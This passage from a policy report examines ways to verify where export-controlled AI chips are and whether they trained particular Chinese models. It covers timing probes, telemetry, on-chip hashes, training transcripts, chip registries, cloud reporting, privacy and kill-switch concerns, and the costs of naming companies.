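- a test of whether data is in the GPU's own memory or somewhere slower.

If an inspector expects a free chip to complete at least two tasks a second, the average answer should take no more than half a second. An average of 0.7 seconds would suggest that the chip was doing something else, though the probe would not show whether that was training. An owner might also keep a spare chip free to answer the inspector, which is one reason to combine the probes with a check of each chip's identity. The researchers describe the measurements as rough indicators, not proofs. The heavier puzzles also use a lot of power.

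Telemetry would provide direct evidence about whether Blackwell chips did the training, which is the weakest step in the inference from DePue's results. But it would show only that a cluster was training something at a particular time, so an investigator would still have to match the dates and the amount of work to a model. The November rule on remote access applies to significant computing power however the customer uses it, so BIS may not need to prove that any training took place.

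### Checking a model's training history

The most complete evidence about how a developer made a model would come from the developer's own records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check those records against the chips. Each chip would periodically store a hash, a short code calculated from the weights in its memory. Changing even one weight gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash. An inspector would later collect hashes from a random sample of chips and ask the developer which training run each came from.

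A fairly small sample can expose a large secret training run. Suppose a data centre has 36,000 chips, the number reportedly going to the Malaysian site for ByteDance, and somebody secretly uses 2,000 of them to train a model. If each of those 2,000 has stored at least one hash, an inspector who examines 53 chips at random has about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. This works only if the inspector has a full list of the chips, so Shavit also proposed tracking who owns them.

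To explain a hash, the developer would hand over a training transcript, which contains the training data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals. Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud worked out how to check one in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks whether the results are close enough to the developer's. The verifier can also test the model on text the developer claims to have used, because a model does slightly better for a while on text it has just seen. If the next saved copy shows no such improvement, the transcript is probably false.

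With these methods, a verifier may need as little as 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training. If that share were enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, checking a two-month run would take about 19 hours on a cluster of the same size. A government could afford that, but the experiments used much smaller models.

Choi and colleagues also want the developer to commit to a random seed in advance, so that it cannot choose convenient starting weights. A transcript and a public signature could be checked against each other. If Moonshot produced a transcript for Kimi K3 with a different seed from the one DePue recovered, or said that it had initialised the model on H800s, the published weights, which anyone can download, would contradict it.

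### Repeating the work on a different chip

A verifier may not have the same chips as the developer, and different chips round numbers differently. Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so tiny differences can grow over thousands of steps. Even one difference in the last digit changes a hash. The verifier must then decide whether a mismatch comes from cheating or from the hardware, and a dishonest developer could hide small changes within whatever difference the verifier allows.

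*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), by Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh, describes a way to handle small differences between the results of the developer's chip and the verifier's. The developer calculates with more digits than the final model needs and rounds the results at each stage, which removes most of the differences. The rest occur when a number falls almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. If the developer's chip gives 0.12499 and the verifier's gives 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places produces 0.12 and 0.13. The developer therefore records which way it rounded such numbers, and the verifier follows the record.

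The method produced identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU, for an image model and a language model with 117 million weights. However, none of the GPUs was a Hopper or Blackwell chip, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses more than 400 times as many weights for each token as that language model. If the two sides still disagree when using the method, they can find the first step where their results differ by repeatedly halving the search range, which would take about 20 comparisons for a run of a million steps.

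In 2025 the company Gensyn described RepOps, a library that fixes the order of each calculation so that different chips give exactly the same answer. Cankaya's 2026 program instead imitates a particular chip's rounding on an ordinary processor, though Cankaya tested it on running models, not on training them. Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification in 2025 for international agreements on AI, with checks that reinforce one another. Rahman and Tajdari present their classifier as evidence for one of those layers.

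The rounding differences could help enforce export controls. If a verifier repeated part of K3's training on a GB300 and matched every digit, but could not match them on an H200 with the same software, this would be strong evidence that Blackwell chips had done that part of the training. A developer that used RepOps or the 2024 method would make its transcript easier to check, but would also remove this evidence of which chips it used.

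### Who reports to whom

None of these technical checks identifies a chip's buyer or tenant. A registry could do so by recording each chip's serial number, buyer and location. Mobile networks already use registers to block stolen phones. IAPS explains that each phone sends its unique number when it joins a network, and the network checks it against a list of stolen phones. A chip can work without contacting anyone, so officials would have to combine a chip registry with location checks or inspections. If a location check failed to show that a chip registered in Johor was near Singapore, officials could use the registry to find which company to question first.

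Several partial reporting systems already exist or are on the way:

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters seeking a licence to sell H200s to China | Remote users from China and seven other places | BIS | In force since January 2026 |
| Exporters selling to American companies' data centres in five named countries, including Malaysia and Thailand | The sale | BIS | In force since November 2026 |
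| Neoclouds outside the United States | Identity and location of their Nvidia GPUs | BIS, during audits | Announced by Nvidia in November 2026 |
| Companies to be named in a future rule | Chips whose location nobody can confirm, and signs of tampering | BIS | Part of the Chip Security Act |
| Sellers and owners of chips | Serial number, buyer and location | A central registry | Proposed by researchers |

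The committee's version of the Act would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory. A voluntary record might leave out the sales that an investigator needs to see, and even a compulsory one would be only as accurate as the information companies report. For example, the shell company in Malaysia would have registered its 2,400 chips at the address where inspectors first saw them.

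Cloud providers know who pays the bill and how long a job runs, which a chip seller does not. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training certain large models. The department had not completed the rule a year later, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The same order had required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about a tenth of that, so a threshold set for the largest American models would have missed it.

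A provider also sees only its own part of a customer's work. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated companies. Each cluster has a total processing performance of 10.8 million, just under BIS's limit of 12 million. The ten together have nine times the limit, but no single provider would notice. An agency that received reports from all ten could add them up, but only if the developer had used its real name or someone had traced the owners of its shell companies. A telemetry classifier could help by showing which of the small clusters were training models at the same time.

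### What each method can prove

The methods differ most in whose help they need and in whether they work for chips that are already in use.

| Method | What it can prove | Whose cooperation it needs | Chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | A chip was within a certain distance of a landmark | Chipmaker and owner | Yes, with a software or firmware update |
| Inspection | Particular chips were at a site on a particular day | Owner, and usually the local government | Yes |
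| Telemetry classifier | A chip was probably training some model | Operator; also the chipmaker if nobody trusts the operator | Partly: the measurements exist but are easy to fake |
| Timing probes | A chip was free or busy | Operator | Yes |
| Hashes stored on the chip | A chip held weights from a particular training run | Chipmaker, owner and developer | Only after a secure update, and only for later runs |
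| Training transcript | Certain data, code and computing produced the weights | Developer | Yes, if the developer kept the records |
| Chip registry | Who was on record as owning a chip | Sellers and owners | Only if someone adds old sales |
| Cloud customer checks | Who rented computing power, and how much | Cloud provider | Yes |

Of these methods, a training transcript would add the most to DePue's evidence, because it concerns the same model. Location checks and customer records concern the chips, so an investigator would still have to show that the model was trained on those chips.

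Most of the new technology comes too late for the six models that match Blackwell, because their developers have finished training them. A location check would show where a chip is now, which may not be where it was in the spring. The useful evidence is in records that companies already hold, such as cloud bills, access logs, old power readings and saved copies of the weights. A Chinese developer has little reason to share its records with American officials and would be hard to compel to do so.

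A foreign cloud provider has more to lose, because it needs American chips. If the provider in Thailand still serves Moonshot, it has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. As part of the application, BIS could ask for the rental dates and the number of GB300s, and compare them with the time and computing power that training K3 would have required.

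## Privacy, trade secrets and the cost of being inspected

Almost every kind of evidence about chips reveals more than the fact an investigator wants. If a cloud provider in Thailand gave BIS its rental records for GB300s, for example, BIS would also learn what each customer paid and how long each job ran. Companies worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, and some also fear that a system built to monitor chips could switch them off. Testing published weights avoids both problems, but it lets an outsider publicly accuse a company that never agreed to be inspected.

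### What each kind of evidence exposes

| Evidence | What it exposes | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Seed, chip generation, and which models grew from the same starting weights | Anyone |
| Location check | A chip's approximate position and when it is online | Whoever runs the landmark servers |
| Telemetry | Working hours, approximate model size, length of training runs | The operator and anyone who receives its reports |
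| Cloud customer records | Names, payments and amount of computing rented | The provider and anyone who receives its reports |
| Training transcript | Training data, code and intermediate weights | The verifier |

A developer that publishes its weights chooses to make every number public, so an analyst who searches them for a seed takes nothing the developer had withheld. US trade-secret law also expressly allows people to reverse-engineer a product they obtained lawfully. But DeepSeek and Moonshot did not disclose which chips they used for their newest models. The seed has little commercial value, but the type of chip can be sensitive in Beijing as well as in Washington. The headline of Ferreira's July article alleged that Moonshot had circumvented Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. A developer might therefore want to hide its Blackwell chips from its own government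 even if it had rented them lawfully.

Telemetry is harder to assess. Rahman and Tajdari call their nine measurements privacy-preserving because they include no weights, data or code, but someone who collects them can still work out a lot about a model. If a job fills 120 gigabytes on each of eight chips, the model takes up at most 960 gigabytes, or 960 billion weights at one byte each. The number of chips and the length of a training run give a rough figure for total computing, from which a rival could guess when the next model will be ready.

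More detailed measurements expose more. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that used 24 internal counters to distinguish types of inference work with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. Reading those counters made the work take at least 13 times as long, so nobody would run it continuously. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. An inspector with instruments inside the building might therefore learn things that basic telemetry leaves out.

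Location checks expose the least. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that a check based on delay would reveal nothing about the customer's work, "not even where exactly the chip is". His point about location holds for a single distant landmark, which places the chip only within a large circle. Several nearby landmarks would narrow the area, and at 10 kilometres, the best precision that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy mentions, an official could often identify the data centre. A verifier that wants to know only whether a chip is in China can avoid this by using fewer landmarks and deleting the reply times.

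### Keeping secrets from a verifier

Developers have the most to lose from sharing a training transcript, because it would reveal the data selection and training methods they have refined over several years. Competitors cannot buy these methods the way they can buy chips, and a leak is permanent. A Chinese developer would also be showing these secrets to a government that openly wants to slow its progress. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement agencies without Beijing's approval, so even a willing developer might not be able to cooperate with BIS.

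Confidential computing could reduce the risk. The chip keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area, and signs a statement identifying the program running there. A developer could load its transcript into this area, where a program agreed in advance would repeat some of the training and report only whether the results matched. CNAS argues that such designs could let an outsider verify how a chip is being used without secret surveillance or theft of intellectual property, but warns that commercial versions are not generally built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access. An observer could also still see how long the program ran and how much data was loaded. Both sides would have to trust the chip too, which would be difficult if an American company made it and the developer suspected a backdoor.

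Hashes let a developer commit to a fact now and prove it later. They hide a full set of weights well but a 32-bit seed badly, because a verifier could hash all 4.3 billion possible seeds within seconds on a modern GPU and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the seed before hashing it, and revealing the string only when it has to prove its claim. Hashes stored on chips during training would still show how often the weights changed and whether two chips held the same ones.

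A neutral inspector could examine the records on the developer's premises and report only a conclusion. This needs no new hardware, but the inspector would remember their contents and might later work for a competitor. It would also be hard to find an organisation that both the US and Chinese governments considered neutral.

The verifier could also report only a yes or no. A single answer reveals very little, but several together can reveal much more. If a developer trained a model on up to 64 trillion tokens, six yes-or-no questions could narrow the total to a range of 1 trillion. The two sides would therefore need to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often the verifier can ask them.

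Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was almost as accurate with five seconds of telemetry (98.15 per cent) as with 30 seconds (98.21 per cent). A monitor could therefore also delete raw telemetry almost immediately and keep only its estimates of whether the chip was training. Those estimates would still reveal when a run started and stopped.

How much a developer has to reveal depends on what it is trying to establish. To dispute DePue's reading of Kimi K3, Moonshot would need to reveal only its seed, its initialisation code and a record of the machines that ran that code, none of which contains training data. To prove which chips did the training, it would have to let someone repeat at least part of the run.

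### Backdoors and kill switches

Reporting a chip's location and disabling the chip are different functions, but policy proposals often present them together. CNAS lists location checks next to offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops after doing the amount of work its licence allows. AI Frontiers mentions "geofencing", which would disable or restrict a chip in an unauthorised country. According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025 left room for remote kill switches later.

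On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice in full. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and claimed American experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. Yicai Global's *China's Cyberspace Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* quotes the same two functions. The notice did not name the experts or include any technical evidence. Nvidia replied that evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control.

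The summons itself imposed no penalty, and the fines that Geopolitechs considered likely were at most 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review would have been far more serious. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed one in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and some Chinese companies had to remove Micron's chips from their supply chains. Beijing could also put pressure on Nvidia less formally. On 12 August, Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work.

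China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so it has an interest in casting doubt on American ones. But the American tracking plans that the regulator cited were real. A proposal aimed at smuggled chips had made lawful ones harder to sell before any tracking law passed.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, set out the company's case against building kill switches or backdoors into its chips in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025). Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and many other systems, and Reber argued that a hacker who learned to use a built-in switch could attack all of them. His main example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip gave the government a way to read users' messages, and researchers soon found flaws that let people tamper with the system.

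This is a strong argument against kill switches, and CNAS also treats the Clipper chip as a warning. The argument is much weaker against a check that only signs a random number and sends it back. Someone who broke that check might be able to fake a location, but could not read a hospital's scans or turn off its scanner. Advocates add that iPhones already report their location and that owners can remotely disable a stolen one. Reber replied that those features are optional and under the user's control, and he was right that a compulsory check on someone else's chips is different.

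The firmware update that would add a location check is a greater risk than the check itself. Whoever can sign a chip's firmware could in principle change much of what the chip does, including whether it works. Nvidia already has that power, but a legal duty to keep the check running could make it harder for owners to refuse an update. Sensible safeguards would include publishing the code, letting independent laboratories compare it with what the chip runs, and prohibiting any disabling function by law.

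In 2026 Nvidia moved towards compulsory reporting without adopting a kill switch. In a 2025 statement, it had supported monitoring software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent". The Fleet Intelligence software that Nvidia announced it would require from foreign neoclouds in November arguably still fits that description, because a provider knows it is there. But consent means less when a company needs Nvidia's chips to stay in business. The Chip Security Act, now part of the negotiated defence bill, would go further and legally require some kind of check on exported chips.

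Chinese buyers have received little reassurance. The H200s that the United States now permits for China must first go through an American laboratory, and buyers who already fear tampering may see this step as a chance to tamper with the chips. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) describes Beijing as hesitant about the H200 but links this to the progress of Chinese chipmakers, so security fears may be only part of the reason.

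Lawful users might not be better off if all checks were rejected. CNAS points out that officials who cannot see where chips go tend to restrict whole categories of exports, which affects many harmless buyers. In October 2023 BIS invited proposals for chips with technical limits on training large models, and it could then exempt such chips from some controls. A buyer in Malaysia might rather have a chip that reports which country it is in than wait a long time for a licence.

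### Will developers publish less?

Developers now know that their weights can reveal which chips they used, and could respond by keeping the weights private. It is too early to measure whether they are doing so, because DePue published only in November 2026. DeepSeek, at least, was still releasing its work less than three weeks later, when it published the code for running V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips. But that release advertised its use of domestic hardware, so it is little evidence of DeepSeek's willingness to reveal American chips.

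Developers seem unlikely to stop releasing open weights on a large scale, because they can hide which chips they used far more easily by changing how they create the starting weights. They would give up the users and reputation that open models bring only if they also feared that people would discover other things from the weights.

DePue's method makes developers more likely to stop naming their hardware, because it could expose a false statement and embarrass them. It could also discourage lawful users from disclosing theirs, since a company that names Blackwell chips it rented in Malaysia may lead investigators to a supplier that now needs a licence to keep serving it. DeepSeek and Moonshot had already stopped naming the hardware for their newest models before the method was public, so export controls and earlier accusations better explain their silence.

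Less disclosure would also weaken the fingerprint method. If developers stop naming the new chips they use, analysts will have fewer models known to come from those chips on which to check the method, and will have to pay for their own test models.

Researchers with no interest in export controls would also lose useful information. Ríos and colleagues argue that developers should name the training and serving hardware whenever they release a model, because a model can perform worse on chips it wasn't trained on. They cite an Epoch AI test in which Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored from about 0 to 85 per cent on the same difficult science questions, depending on which company hosted it. Differences in the hosts' software and settings may explain much of that gap, but a researcher who doesn't know the hardware cannot tell whether the model or the setup caused a low score.

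BIS could reduce the damage by stating that it will not treat a developer's choice to name its hardware as a sign of guilt. It already considers a company's decision to report its own violation a reason to lower the penalty. A similar promise about ordinary technical reports would require little of the agency, though Chinese developers might not believe it.

### Accusing a company by name

A public accusation is difficult to take back if the evidence is wrong, while an official inquiry can end quietly. Customers may leave, and a cloud provider may cancel a contract to avoid trouble with BIS. Investors can react within hours. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in January 2025. MiniMax, one of the four companies in DePue's findings,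 has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026, so a mistake about its chips could cost its shareholders money.

Earlier allegations and tests on physical chips support the findings about DeepSeek and Moonshot, but not those about MiniMax and Ant Group. The findings may therefore have changed the reputations of MiniMax and Ant Group the most, even though they had the least support for those two companies.

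Unemployment Labs stated in its summary that the findings do not establish where the chips were, how the companies got access to them or whether anyone violated export controls. An article can include such caveats without their having much effect on readers. In *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch story, Сизов (2026) noted that nobody had necessarily broken the law. But the headline translates as "Banned Nvidia chips are behind the most powerful AI models in China", and the second paragraph was about the departure of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a company linked to chip smuggling. DePue's results do not connect the four developers to that affair.

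Publishing the code is the best protection for an accused company. The Information relied on unnamed sources when it alleged in December 2025 that DeepSeek had used smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). DeepSeek could deny that account but could not examine the evidence behind it, whereas it can run DePue's code and look for mistakes. Publishing the code also helps developers avoid future detection, but they could learn most of what they need from PyTorch's public source code. Secrecy is easier to justify for a telemetry classifier, because an agency could hide it from operators and still let independent experts test it.

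An analyst can also let the developer answer before publication, much as security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before they announce it. A fair procedure might be:

1. Save a copy of the published weights and record its checksum.
2. Publish a hash of the finished report, which fixes the text without revealing it.
3. Send the developer the seed, layout and code, with a deadline of perhaps two weeks.
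4. Publish the report and code together with any reply.

A developer that had used different chips could respond with its real seed and initialisation code, which should reproduce the surviving weights at least as well as the analyst's version. A guilty company given advance notice could delete rental records or warn a smuggler, although it could not destroy the weights, because the analyst would already have a copy. An analyst who thinks the company is likely to interfere in these ways could tell BIS first and delay contacting the company.

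Even a low error rate can flag many innocent companies in a wide search, so an agency should check each match by another method before naming anyone. Rahman and Tajdari suggest setting the threshold for telemetry according to the purpose, because a regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider would want to avoid flagging honest customers.

### The burden on small cloud providers

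Much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. Whether it owns hundreds of chips or tens of thousands, a provider has to pay a lawyer to read the rules and someone to check customers. Suppose this costs $500,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration. A provider with 333 B200s, about BIS's remote-access threshold, would pay roughly $1,500 per chip, while one with 36,000 would pay about $14.

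BIS's November rule and Nvidia's software requirement are also easier on American providers than on foreign ones. One practical reason is that American authorities can more easily punish a company with offices and property in the United States. But an honest Thai provider has to pay more to prove its honesty, and it may lose some customers to an American competitor.

Small providers would also find it harder to explain why a chip failed to respond to a location check, even when the reason was innocent, since they might have no employee assigned to this work. Regulators could help by providing free software and giving providers time to investigate a missing chip before Nvidia or BIS cuts off supplies. They could also accept a repair record or a short video call as an explanation, and save site visits for chips that don't respond for months.
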